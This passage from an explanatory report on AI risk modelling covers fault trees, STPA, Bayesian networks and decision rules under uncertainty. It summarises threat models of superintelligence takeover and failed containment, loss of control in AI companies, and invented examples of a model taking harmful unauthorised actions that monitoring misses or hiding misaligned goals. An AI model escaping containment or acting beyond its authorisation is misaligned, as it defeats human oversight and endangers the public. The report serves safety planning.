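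Another mistake is to count a shared event twice. Suppose the same defence blocks both routes to a harm, but it fails half the time, and both routes are certain to succeed when it does. The chance of harm is 50 percent. An analyst who treated it as two independent defences, one for each route, would calculate 1 − (0.5 × 0.5), or 75 percent.

### A worked model: superintelligence catastrophe

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a much larger tree of this kind. It defines superintelligence as an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The model covers only one path to superintelligence, in which people build a "seed AI" that improves its own hardware or software, producing a series of increasingly intelligent systems. This process is called takeoff. The resulting superintelligence gains a "decisive strategic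 advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world.

The top event is a major global catastrophe that such a superintelligence causes. For this to happen, the superintelligence must gain the decisive advantage AND act unsafely. Each of these depends on three conditions, and all six must hold:

- superintelligence through takeoff is possible;
- people create a seed AI;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
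- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

If any one of these conditions is missing, the catastrophe cannot happen by this route. People who disagree about the danger can also use the list to find which condition they disagree about. For instance, some researchers whom Barrett and Baum cite doubt the first condition, while others expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to become cooperative, which would remove the fifth.

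The choice of top event is partly a moral one. For their model, Barrett and Baum assume that an AI gaining decisive power over humanity is not in itself a catastrophe, though they call this position contestable. For anyone who rejects that assumption, the first three conditions are enough for a catastrophe, and the part of the tree about goals and deterrence is irrelevant.

The tree divides further below the six conditions. A seed AI could be a new design, an emulation of a whole human brain, or something else. An emulation requires all three steps to succeed: scanning a brain, turning the scan into a digital representation, and running the simulation. A new design could be an AI with roughly human-level general intelligence, a specialist in AI research that is weaker at most other things, a partial copy of the brain, or something else.

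Barrett and Baum add these "other" branches wherever they suspect their list is incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick's extra row for unlisted scenarios has the same purpose, but an "other" branch also has a definite place in the tree. A seed AI of a type nobody has imagined would still have to meet the tree's remaining conditions, such as getting past containment and having unsafe goals. The analyst therefore knows something about the omitted pathway, but not which choices would lead to it.

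A plain fault tree does not distinguish choices from accidents. Barrett and Baum therefore add decision nodes, which they take from influence diagrams, a type of diagram that shows with arrows how decisions and events affect later events. There are five:

- set up review boards for risky research;
- encourage safety research;
- enhance human abilities so that people can keep up with AI;
- confine the AI;
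- have other AIs keep it in check.

In the causal model, a decision has a separate arrow to each event it might influence, because its effect on each may differ. For example, a review board might more easily stop a partial copy of the brain, which could take a large dedicated project, than an AI that emerges from existing networks.

All five decision nodes are measures to reduce the risk. The dangerous choices appear as ordinary events. One of these is the creation of a superintelligence without containment, even though Barrett and Baum suggest that developers might do this deliberately because they want it to gain power. An analyst looking for decisions to avoid would have to redraw such events as decision nodes and name who makes each choice.

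The model has an unusual pair of gates labelled "AND/OR?" in the part of the tree about making the AI's goals safe, where researchers didn't agree on what safety requires. The lower gate joins the failures of four types of measure that developers could build in before takeoff: safe goals, goals that stay stable, openness to later training, and anything else. If any one type of measure would be enough, all four must fail before the built-in protection fails, so the gate is an AND. If all four are needed, the protection fails when any one of them does, so the gate is an OR. The same uncertainty applies to the upper gate, which joins the failure of measures taken before takeoff with the failure of those taken during it.

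The choice of gate can make a very large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four measures fails half the time, independently of the others. The built-in protection then fails about 6 percent of the time with an AND gate and about 94 percent of the time with an OR gate. Experts could therefore agree on every probability in this part of the tree and still disagree widely about the danger. Barrett and Baum suggest calculating the result for each combination of gates and perhaps giving each combination its own probability.

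The paper's own description of containment shows how easy it is to choose the wrong gate. It first says that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail or if the containment of the finished superintelligence fails, which is an OR gate. The next sentence explains this as a case in which the AI takes off and is also not contained, which is an AND gate. The AND gate fits the paper's definition of containment better, because an AI that never takes off gains no decisive advantage.

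The model's structure comes from published literature, particularly Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015). It treats each event as true or false and assigns no probabilities. Barrett and Baum considered many of the values too uncertain to estimate without much more research. The model is therefore best read as a summary of what a fairly small group of writers thought a catastrophe would require, and it can become outdated as their ideas do.

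### Event trees and STPA on one case

A fault tree starts from the harm, but an analyst can also start from the first event or from the people and systems meant to prevent the harm. The cyber chain Chin describes can show the difference. Suppose a company offers a model with strong cyber capabilities through its own online service, where an automated filter checks requests and a monitoring team can cut off accounts. An attacker sends a disguised request for help breaking into a power company.

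An event tree runs forward from that request. Does the filter refuse it? If not, does the monitoring team notice? If the team notices, does it cut off the account in time? If the attacker gets the help, do the power company's defences stop the intrusion? The tree shows the order in which the safeguards come into play and which ones remain if one fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Engineers often combine the two, using an event tree for the sequence and a fault tree to explain why each safeguard might fail.

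Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, treats harm as a problem of inadequate control. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes four stages. Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they map who or what controls each process. Third, they work out how each control action could be unsafe, and fourth, they describe what could lead a controller to act that way. A controller can be an algorithm, a person or an organisation, as *From Silos to Systems* (2024) explains. In the cyber case, cutting off an account is one control action that can be unsafe in several ways.

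| The action is unsafe when | Example |
|---|---|
| the team takes it but should not | The team cuts off the power company's own security staff, who were using the model to find and repair the weakness |
| the team does not take it | The filter passes the disguised request, and the team never hears of it |
| the timing is wrong | The team cuts off the attacker after the model has already given the help |
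| it does not last long enough | The team restores the attacker's access while the attack is still going on |

The event tree would probably omit the first row, because it covers whether a safeguard worked but not whether the safeguard could do harm. It would record the second row as "monitoring team fails to notice". An analyst using STPA would also ask why the team failed to notice, and might find that the filter reports only the requests it refuses, so the team can't see the ones it lets through. In that case, the filter and the team may both have done what their designers intended. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the more general point that a loss can occur even when every component works properly. It also predicts that bad timing will be particularly hard to correct where AI systems act much faster than the people controlling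 them.

STPA can also reveal that nobody is responsible for an action. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally, which they reconstructed from public documents. Using a related method that treats published safety frameworks as design documents, they found a named controller with authority to expand a model's deployment but none with authority to reduce it. The documents also mentioned the power to pause or restrict a system without naming who holds it. They note that companies may have such people and not say so. Still, an analyst drawing an event tree could easily write "company pauses the system: yes or no" without checking whether anyone has the authority to pause it.

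STPA is useful for finding decisions to avoid because it links each unsafe action to a controller. However, it shows only that the action could lead to a loss. To find out whether the loss could also happen without that action, the analyst still needs to compare the different routes to the loss. A fault tree's AND and OR gates allow this comparison.

### Feedback and gradual harm

Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees and event trees for their study because both trace accidents to the failure of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event. A gradual loss of control may have no such event.

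Trees also have difficulty representing feedback. Influence in a tree runs only from cause to effect, but attackers and defenders respond to each other. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where attackers learn from the first 100 failed attempts when designing the next one. A tree that gives every attempt the same chance of success will underestimate the risk that one eventually succeeds.

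Chin's pathway for gradual loss of control doesn't start on a single day or with a single decision. AI systems become capable of many tasks, their use spreads, and people lose their jobs to them, then eventually lose their autonomy and the ability to meet their basic needs. Chin notes that intervening early is difficult because capable AI is largely desirable. As a precedent, Chin describes the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell and recovered in less than half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion in value. One large sell order set off the crash and high-frequency trading algorithms made it worse, but markets had taken years to become so dependent on automated trading. A tree that began with the sell order would be accurate but would omit this growing dependence, which is most of the explanation.

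Chin recommends traditional techniques for risks with a linear pathway, such as cyberattacks, and STPA for those without one. STPA deals with feedback directly because its basic unit is a loop in which a controller acts on a process and receives information back. For slow change, Carlucci and colleagues add the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which looks at how ordinary variations in daily work can weaken safeguards even when no control fails outright.

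This answer works well for harms that develop inside an organisation. It is less convincing for job losses across an economy, where thousands of employers each make a small choice and none controls the total. An analyst could treat the government as the controller and ask what it fails to do, but that choice is debatable and largely determines the result. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would draw different control structures from the same sources, but argue that the method at least lets others check these judgements. Their study covers only the AI company, so it does not test the method on harms across an economy.

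Another option is a Bayesian network, in which arrows run from causes to effects and each event has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. This helps most when one cause affects several steps. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90 percent of the time, while the others succeed at each step 10 percent of the time. Each step then succeeds half the time on average, so an analyst who treated the steps as independent would put the chance of both succeeding at 25 percent. The actual chance is 41 percent, because the attackers who get through the first step are mostly the skilled ones. A careful event tree can produce the same number, but a network also shows the reason for it, and analysts can update it with evidence from new tests or incidents.

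Bayesian networks represent feedback much less well. Jackson and colleagues note that a standard network cannot contain loops, so it has to be extended, commonly by repeating the network for each period of time so that this year's attacks affect next year's defences. The probability tables also grow quickly. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 rows, and hardly any data exist to fill it. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on which type of model suits which AI risk.

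Analysts can use more than one method. A fault tree suits a harm that follows from a distinct act, such as a release, and an STPA finding like "the team cuts off the account too late" can become an event in that tree. Gradual harms are the hardest to include. Analysts who prefer scenarios with clear triggers are less likely to add them to the set, and any they do add may not fit the tree. Gradual harms can therefore be left out without anyone judging them unlikely, so an analyst who uses a tree should keep a list of the pathways that did not fit.

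## How the model shows which decisions to avoid

After finishing a fault tree, an analyst can list its minimal cut sets and look for decisions among the events in them. A decision that belongs to none of these sets makes no difference to whether the harm occurs. Avoiding a decision that belongs to only some of them blocks those routes to the harm and leaves the others open.

### Minimal cut sets

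*Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) explains the idea with a "fish doorbell" in the Dutch city of Utrecht. An underwater camera films fish waiting at a lock. Members of the public watching online can ring a virtual doorbell to alert the lock operator, who can also watch the camera directly. The lock does not open if the electricity fails or if neither the public nor the operator acts.

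Any combination of failures that keeps the lock shut is a cut set. A power cut together with an inattentive public is one, but the public's inattention adds nothing to it. A cut set is minimal when every event in it is needed, which leaves only two here: {electricity fails} and {public fails, operator fails}. In symbols, let Φ(C) = 1 mean that the harm occurs when exactly the events in C occur. Then C is a minimal cut set if

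Φ(C) = 1, and Φ(C′) = 0 for every smaller set C′ within C.

The harm occurs whenever all the events in at least one minimal cut set occur. If one of those events is a decision, avoiding that decision means that no minimal cut set containing it can be completed. This prevents the harm entirely only if every minimal cut set contains that decision.

The small power-grid tree built earlier has three minimal cut sets:

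- {unsafeguarded release, adaptation, defences miss the attack, attackers reach the controls}
- {theft, defences miss the attack, attackers reach the controls}
- {a rival's model, defences miss the attack, attackers reach the controls}

Only the first of the three includes the developer's release, but all three include the failure of the defences. If better defences would certainly have caught the attack, the harm can't happen unless the grid operator chooses to leave the defences unchanged.

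To rule out a harm completely, somebody has to prevent at least one event in every minimal cut set. The NASA manual *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) calls a collection of such events a path set. If none of the events in a path set occur, the harm can't occur either. For the fish doorbell, keeping the power on and having either the public or the operator pay attention is enough. The most useful path set for a planner consists entirely of decisions, because avoiding them doesn't depend on luck.

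Touzet and colleagues recommend using minimal cut sets to decide which parts of an AI risk model to quantify and mitigate first. In a small tree an analyst can list these sets by hand, but some engineering trees have more than a million. Fault-tree software then drops any set whose probability is below a cutoff, such as one in a trillion. AI risk analysts often have no agreed probabilities to compare with a cutoff. They could keep only the sets with the fewest events, but they might then discard a large set that is more likely than a small one.

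### Kinds of decision

In each cut set, the analyst has to mark the events that somebody chooses. Some are easy to overlook because nothing breaks. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a bridge that works as designed but opens at the wrong moment because of its attendant's command.

Some decisions start a pathway. The clearest example in Barrett and Baum's model of a superintelligence catastrophe is the decision to create a seed AI, since nothing later in the model can happen without one. Avoiding such a decision is very effective if everybody does it, but other people can often make the same decision. Barrett and Baum's review boards could disallow risky projects or steer funds away from them, but one country's board may have no power over projects in another, and any board could miss a secret project.

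Other decisions remove a safeguard or go ahead without one. Developers might create a superintelligence without containment, even if they don't want it to gain power, because they think containment would fail or because they have no means of containing it. Even developers who can't contain a system can decline to build it, so it is more accurate to write the decision as "go ahead without containment" than as "containment is unavailable".

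A safeguard can also weaken through many small changes, none of which looks like a decision to remove it. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents describe the controls that enforce AI companies' internal rules, such as limits on which commands an AI agent may run, but not who writes the rules. Code reviewers check changes one at a time and may not notice their combined effect. An analyst could represent this as a decision to leave nobody in charge of the rules as a whole.

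A failure to act is a third kind of decision. Barrett and Baum include "no attempt" among the ways an effort to make an AI's goals safe could fail. The others are a mistaken theory, faulty implementation, interference by an adversary, and anything else. Their model joins these with OR, so a developer who makes an attempt removes one cause of failure and leaves the other four. A failure to act also has to be assigned to someone. The controller that fails to act may be an AI agent, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. If such an agent fails to raise an alarm, the decision to avoid may be somebody's earlier choice to give it that job without a backup.

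Finally, some decisions can't be undone. Barrett and Baum distinguish a soft takeoff, which is slow enough for people to intervene, from a hard one, which is too fast. If takeoff is hard, developers can't correct mistakes in the AI's goals after launch. Minimal cut sets don't show this, because they list events but not when each happens or whether anyone could reverse it. Engineers have a special gate for events that must happen in a particular order, but it doesn't record whether there was time to intervene, so the analyst has to note that separately.

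One decision can be of several kinds. Publishing a model's weights without safeguards, for instance, starts a pathway, omits a protection and is irreversible.

### A worked example

The following example is invented, including all its numbers. An AI company faces two decisions. Decision A is to use a new model inside the company before testing ends, which starts a pathway. Decision S is to postpone a security upgrade, a failure to act that leaves a safeguard missing. There are also four chance events, independent of one another:

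| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| B: the model takes a harmful unauthorised action | 5% |
| C: monitoring misses the action | 20% |
| T: somebody steals the model | 10% |
| M: the thief causes mass harm | 10% |

Three minimal cut sets lead to the harm:

- {A, B, C}: staff use the model early, it takes a harmful action, and monitoring misses it.
- {A, S, B}: staff use the model early without the upgrade, and it takes a harmful action. With the old security, the company can't stop the action in time even if monitoring catches it.
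- {S, T, M}: the company postpones the upgrade, somebody steals the model, and the thief causes mass harm.

If the company takes both decisions, B alone is enough for the harm, and so are T and M together. The risk is therefore

P(harm) = 1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.10 × 0.10) = 5.95%

If it uses the model early but installs the upgrade, only {A, B, C} remains, with a probability of 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 percent. If it waits for the tests but postpones the upgrade, only {S, T, M} remains, also at 1 percent. If it avoids both decisions, the risk from the routes in the model is zero. The pair {A, S} is the only minimal path set made up entirely of decisions. Each of the six others requires the company to be certain of preventing at least one chance event. For example, the company could safely use the model early if it installed the upgrade and monitoring never missed anything.

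Avoiding either decision alone lowers the risk by 4.95 percentage points, but avoiding both lowers it by only 5.95. This is because avoiding either one is enough to rule out {A, S, B}, the most likely of the three sets. Whichever decision the company avoids second therefore seems to lower the risk by just one point. Two managers, each responsible for one decision, could both use these figures to argue that the other's decision is the one that matters.

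Adding up the probabilities of the three cut sets, which gives 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 percent, would also be a mistake. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that fault-tree software often uses this sum, and that it is usually accurate when most event probabilities are below 10 percent. A decision somebody has taken has a probability of 100 percent, so a model with many decisions can easily fail to meet that condition. Here the sum counts {A, B, C} separately, although with both decisions taken {A, B, C} can't happen without {A, S, B} happening too.

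The example also shows a weakness in the usual test for trimming a story, which is to drop any event if the harm would have occurred without it. Suppose the company makes both decisions, the model takes a harmful action and monitoring misses it. The upgrade alone would not have prevented the harm, because nobody saw the action. Perfect monitoring alone would not have prevented it either, because the old security couldn't stop the action. The test would therefore drop both failures, and postponing the upgrade would no longer be listed as a decision to avoid.

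Caltais and colleagues studied three formal definitions of when an event causes a failure. Under two of them, every event in every minimal cut set that occurred counts as a cause, so the postponed upgrade and the monitoring failure would both qualify. This is a good reason to check a story's events against the whole model before discarding any of them.

### When avoiding a decision causes harm

Now suppose the analyst left out a pathway. If the company avoids early use, there is a probability x that a less careful rival takes the lead and causes the same harm. This pathway is independent of the theft, and it doesn't occur if the company goes ahead with A.

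If the company has postponed the upgrade, early use gives a risk of 5.95 percent, while waiting gives 1 − 0.99 × (1 − x). The two are equal when x is 5 percent, and above that, waiting is worse. If the company has installed the upgrade, early use gives a risk of 1 percent and waiting gives x, so waiting is worse once x exceeds 1 percent. The chance of theft affects neither threshold, because it is the same whether or not the company waits. The table shows the risks when x is 3 percent.

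| Decisions taken | Risk in the original model | Risk with the rival pathway, x = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Early use and postponed upgrade | 5.95% | 5.95% |
| Postponed upgrade only | 1% | 3.97% |
| Early use only | 1% | 1% |
| Neither | 0% | 3% |

In the original model, the best choice was to avoid both decisions. With the rival included, a company that has postponed its upgrade should still wait for the tests, but one that has installed it should not wait. The advice "Don't use the model before testing ends" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the state of the company's security and includes an assumption about rivals.

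The advice about the upgrade holds up better, because installing it lowers the risk whether or not the company uses the model early, for any value of x below 100 percent. The upgrade itself might still do harm in some way, but this omission doesn't affect the advice.

A standard fault tree could not have revealed the problem, because it cannot represent a harm that comes from avoiding a decision. As Caltais and colleagues explain, such trees contain no negation, so a combination of events that causes the harm still causes it when further events are added. Avoiding a decision therefore never raises the risk in a standard tree, and an analyst who relies on one will always find that avoiding every decision is safest.

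The missing cut set is {not A, the rival causes the harm}, which requires a NOT gate. Barrett and Baum mention NOT gates among the components of fault trees, and they say a race between AI projects could be a reason to launch earlier. Analysts who use STPA are more likely to notice such a pathway, because they already ask how both taking an action and not taking it could be unsafe.

As a simpler precaution, Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to show on the tree whatever lies just outside the analysis and the state they assume it is in. Here that would be a box labelled "no rival takes the lead". The box wouldn't supply a value for x, but a manager reading the tree could see that the advice depends on this assumption and ask somebody to check it.

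The thresholds also reduce how much people have to agree on. Jackson and colleagues describe both the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios and the values in them as contested, and estimates of x would probably vary a lot. But a company that has postponed its upgrade can use the same advice whether x is 0.5 percent or 4 percent. The disagreement matters only if the estimates fall on both sides of 5 percent. The company then needs a decision rule that works without agreed probabilities. The thresholds don't help with a pathway that nobody has thought of, and the likelihood of missing one depends on who supplied the scenarios.

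### Birnbaum importance

A tree with dozens of events needs a systematic way to compare them. Engineers use importance measures, and Birnbaum's is among the easiest to apply to decisions. For an event E,

I(E) = P(harm if E occurs) − P(harm if E does not occur)

Stamatelatos and colleagues explain how to calculate the importance of E. The analyst works out the risk with the probability of E set to 1, then with it set to 0, holding every other probability constant. The importance of E is the difference between the two results.

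In the original version of the invented example, early use has an importance of 5.95 − 1 = 4.95 percentage points if the company postpones the upgrade, and 1 − 0 = 1 point if it installs it. Adding the rival with x at 3 percent changes these values to about 2 and −2 points. The negative value means that avoiding early use would raise the risk if the company installs the upgrade. A standard tree can't produce a negative value, so an analyst who finds one at least knows that the model allows for harm from holding back.

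Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on how likely the event itself is. This can be a drawback for accidents, because a very rare event can get a high score. The model's harmful action scores 99 points when the company takes both decisions, since harm is certain if the action happens and has a 1 percent chance otherwise. For decisions, this independence is an advantage, because a company choosing whether to use a model early can compare the two outcomes without predicting its own choice.

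The importance measure can mislead, as in the case of the monitoring failure. If a company uses the model early and postpones the security upgrade, a monitoring failure has zero importance, because the old security can't stop the model's action even when monitoring catches it. A company that ranked its spending by importance might therefore cut the monitoring team. Once it installed the upgrade, the importance of a monitoring failure would rise to 5 points, and monitoring would be the only protection left against a harmful action by the model. Before acting on a low score, an analyst should recalculate it with the other recommended changes in place.

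According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, fewer than 20 percent of the events in many past fault trees accounted for more than 90 percent of the risk. Scores often differed by factors of ten or more, so the ranking didn't depend much on precise data. Those fault trees described engineered systems, and the pattern may not hold for AI. In the original version of the example, early use and the postponed upgrade tie at 4.95 points when the chance of theft is 10 percent. At 30 percent, the upgrade scores 6.85 and early use 4.85. If experts can't agree whether the chance of theft is 10 or 30 percent, they have no firm basis for ranking the two.

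The measure also changes only one event at a time. Analysts can vary several decisions together to see how they interact, but the number of combinations grows quickly, from four for two yes-or-no decisions to more than a million for twenty. One way to keep this manageable is to split the decisions into groups whose minimal cut sets share no events with those of other groups, and analyze each group separately. Such groups affect one another very little when the probabilities are small.

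### The timing of superintelligence

Some decisions don't fit a yes-or-no event. Barrett and Baum discuss one such decision, when to create a seed AI. The timing affects both whether containment fails and whether the resulting superintelligence acts unsafely, the two halves of their model, and may well make one more likely and the other less likely.

Creating a seed AI earlier could make containment easier. Barrett and Baum cite papers from 2010 and 2012 which suggest that an earlier seed AI is more likely to have a soft takeoff, because the hardware and programming languages available would tend to make it slower. A soft takeoff would give people time to step in. But creating the AI earlier also leaves researchers less time to work out how to give it safe goals.

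The choice between early and late creation could be finely balanced, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that with early creation, containment fails 50 percent of the time and the AI acts unsafely in 80 percent of those cases, for a risk of 40 percent. With late creation, suppose containment fails 90 percent of the time and the AI acts unsafely in 40 percent of those cases, for a risk of 36 percent. Waiting is then slightly better. If early containment failed only 40 percent of the time, the early risk would fall to 32 percent and waiting would be worse. We would need real probabilities to tell from the model which option is safer.

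The model shows that the best time to launch a seed AI depends on how developers plan to make it safe. Some researchers want mathematical proofs that the safety measures are correct before anyone launches one. Requiring proofs would probably delay the launch but would not guarantee safety. Others would shape the AI's goals by training it as it improves, which allows an earlier launch but works only if takeoff is soft. Supporters of proofs object that without them, developers may wrongly believe that an AI's goals will stay safe outside its training environment.

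An analyst who couldn't recommend a launch date could still recommend against combinations of timing and method that don't fit together. Developers who plan to train the AI during takeoff should not launch it if they expect a hard takeoff. Developers who delay to obtain proofs should not launch without them, because they would have given up the chance of a slower takeoff and gained nothing by waiting.

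## Choosing what to avoid when likelihoods are disputed

Nobody can avoid every decision that a causal model links to harm, because many are opposites, such as releasing an AI model early and holding it back. Almost any choice leads to harm in some scenario, so a decision's place in a pathway to harm is not enough reason to rule it out.

The company could compare expected losses if everyone agreed on the probabilities, but people who make decisions about AI often face deep uncertainty, meaning they can't agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), an earlier paper by Mengesha, describes two ways planning then fails. Either the parties reach deadlock over their assumptions, or they commit to one set and the plan fails when events turn out differently. Decision theorists have proposed several rules that don't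 require probabilities.

### Minimax loss and minimax regret

Suppose a company must deploy a new model now or wait for more tests. The table gives invented losses to society on an arbitrary scale. In the benign scenario, the model is safe and no rival is close. In the race scenario, the model is also safe, but a careless rival takes the lead if the company waits. In the last scenario, the model has harmful goals that its developers haven't noticed but more tests would probably reveal.

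| Decision | Benign | Race | Hidden misalignment | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Wait | 5 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 30 |

The minimax loss rule picks the option whose largest loss is smallest, which here is waiting. The minimax regret rule uses each option's regret, which is its loss minus the loss of the best option in the same scenario. Waiting in a race has a regret of 40 − 10 = 30, and deploying a misaligned model has a regret of 100 − 20 = 80. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, so it also picks waiting.

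The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the only scenarios were the race and a war with a loss of 100 if the company deploys and 99 if it waits. Under minimax loss, the company would wait, because that reduces the worst loss by one point, even though waiting loses 30 points more in the race. Under minimax regret, it would deploy, because the war is almost equally bad either way. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, says the worst-case approach is often too conservative. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents minimax regret as attractive because it measures how far a choice could fall short of the best one available.

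If the hidden misalignment scenario is deleted from the original table, deployment has the smaller loss in both remaining scenarios, so it is the best choice under minimax loss, minimax regret and any set of probabilities. An analyst who had never thought of hidden misalignment would see an easy decision and have no reason to look further. The paper on superintelligence describes decision theory as the study of choice among "known unknowns", and no rule of this kind can account for a scenario missing from the table.

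Climate researchers apply minimax regret to much larger tables. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) combines published components into 100 different models of the climate and the economy and looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Its title states the main result. Within each model, the researchers average over uncertain values, but they assign no probabilities to the models themselves. AI risk analysts could make a similar compromise, for example by agreeing on how often a monitoring system misses an attack while leaving open whether an AI could improve itself too fast for anyone to intervene.

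### Near-duplicates and extreme stories

Planners who distrust worst-case rules may prefer to count the scenarios in which each option does better, but the result then depends on which scenarios are included, as it did with the terrorism-heavy US planning scenarios. Deployment does better in two of the three scenarios above. If the analyst had included three scenarios of hidden misalignment instead of one, differing only in which system the model sabotaged, waiting would do better in three of the five.

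Averaging has the same weakness. If the three original scenarios get equal weight, the average loss is about 37 for deployment and 22 for waiting. With three versions of the race scenario instead of one, the averages become 26 and 29, and the advice changes from waiting to deployment.

Giving every state of the world equal probability is known as the Laplace rule, and its sensitivity to duplicates is the most influential objection to it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that the objection proves too much. He shows that a rule which ignores duplicates must break at least one of four other conditions:

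- adding an option does not change how two existing options compare;
- if two options differ only in which of two states brings which outcome, and neither state seems more probable, the options rank equally;
- an option that is at least as good in every state and better in one ranks higher;
- if one option is at least as good as another, and that one is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

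Comparisons of this kind go back to Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, who studied decision rules through the axioms they satisfy.

Duplicating a scenario does not affect either minimax rule, since copying a column does not change the largest number in a row, but both rules break other conditions. Minimax loss ranks two options equally if their worst outcomes are the same, even when one is better in every other scenario. Adding an option that nobody should take can change which option minimax regret recommends. Suppose the company could also release the model without any safeguards, for a gain of 80 in the benign scenario, a loss of 10 in a race and a loss of 300 if the model is misaligned. The rule rejects this option because its maximum regret is 280. But the option's gain in the benign scenario raises the maximum regret of waiting from 30 to 85, while that of ordinary deployment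 stays at 80, so the rule now recommends ordinary deployment.

A single extreme scenario can also decide the result of either minimax rule. Suppose someone adds a scenario in which a hostile government seizes the lead while the company waits. The loss is 200 if the company waits and 10 if it deploys. Both rules switch to deployment, however far-fetched the scenario is. Supporters of waiting could then respond with an even worse scenario about deployment.

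Analysts can reduce the first problem by merging near-duplicate stories, as they would in a fault tree. They can limit the influence of extreme stories by requiring some evidence for each causal link in a story before including it. This means deciding which stories are too unlikely to include, so a rule without probabilities still depends on a rough judgement of likelihood.

### Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails

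Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making (RDM), which starts from a proposed plan and searches for the conditions that would make it fail. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as a way to use computers for better decisions rather than better predictions. He illustrates the difference with an argument between colleagues at RAND during the 1982 Falklands War. While the British task force was sailing south, sceptics challenged the combat modellers to predict the outcome. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for insight. Lempert thinks the sceptics should have asked whether the simulations could help the British decide which forces to bring.

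In RDM, analysts and decision-makers first agree on the goals, the options and the uncertainties. A computer then calculates how each option performs under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and statistical software searches for the conditions that best separate the failures from the successes. The group uses these conditions to compare and improve the options, often by adding signposts, which are events that would trigger a change of plan. Then it tests the revised options.

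An early application to climate policy compared a carbon tax, technology subsidies, both together and neither across 1,611 simulated futures. The combination did well by minimax regret and by a looser test, which favors options whose regret stays low across a wide range of futures. The looser test depends less on one extreme future, but because it counts futures, near-duplicates can affect its result.

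In the deployment example, the conditions for failure are easy to find. Deploying does badly if the model is misaligned, and waiting does badly in a race. A planner might then look for an option that copes with both, such as releasing the model to a few hundred closely monitored users. If the losses from this option were 2 in the benign scenario, 20 in a race and 35 with hidden misalignment, its largest loss would be 35 and its largest regret 15, both lower than for either original option. Finding such options is probably the most useful part of RDM for choosing what to avoid, because it can change the advice from "don't deploy" to "don't deploy to everyone at once".

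Robust decision making (RDM) needs a model that can run many times, and AI risk has no equivalent of the simulations that climate economists use. An analyst could instead vary the probabilities in a fault tree, along with any AND or OR gates that are uncertain. The search would still cover only the conditions included in the tree.

### No-regret and worst-case rules

Mengesha and colleagues apply the principles of RDM to what a government would need to be able to do in an AI crisis, such as cutting off access to a deployed model. They rate each capability in each scenario. A is 1 if the capability applies, N is 1 if the response would fail without it, E is its effectiveness from 1 to 3, and X is the harm or cost of using it, also from 1 to 3. Each scenario also has a severity, S, of which 3 means existential. A decision rule is then a set of conditions, and a capability's score is the share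 of scenarios in which it meets them:

- no-regret: A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2;
- worst-case: N = 1, E ≥ 2 and S = 3.

The team describes a "no-regret" capability as one that is useful whatever happens and never backfires, but the formula is more lenient, since it allows side effects that are significant but not severe. This sense of "no-regret" is unrelated to minimax regret. The worst-case rule also has a broader version that includes non-existential global catastrophes.

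In the pilot, most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking. Two capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, came at or near the top under almost every rule. If a full study confirmed this, a government could start building them before settling how much risk it was willing to accept. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities effective enough to stop the chain of events. Under that rule, the score for mobilising institutions fell to 0.04, and containing a deployed model came first with 0.32.

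The evidence is thin, as Mengesha and colleagues say. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and the raters were members of the research team. Only seven scenarios counted as existential. The agreement between the rules is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules that agreed all require E ≥ 2 and so rely on many of the same ratings. The one rule that required E = 3 gave a different order. The pilot shows that planners can compare rules with little effort once they have the ratings, but it is weak evidence that the choice of rule doesn't matter.

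An analyst could adapt the no-regret rule to decisions to avoid by rating each refusal on the scenarios in which it would help without causing severe harm. In the earlier example, installing the security upgrade instead of postponing it would rate well, and waiting for the tests instead of starting use early would rate less well.

### Whether to put probabilities on pathways

As with the rival in that earlier example, probabilities can help even when people disagree about them. Let m be the probability of hidden misalignment in the deployment example and r the probability of a race, with the benign scenario making up the rest. The expected losses are:

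Deploy now: 10r + 100m

Wait: 5(1 − r − m) + 40r + 20m

Waiting has the lower expected loss when m is greater than (1 + 5r)/17. If m is below about 6 percent, deployment is better for any value of r, and if m is above about 27 percent, waiting is better for any value of r. Between these limits, the better choice depends on how likely the race is.

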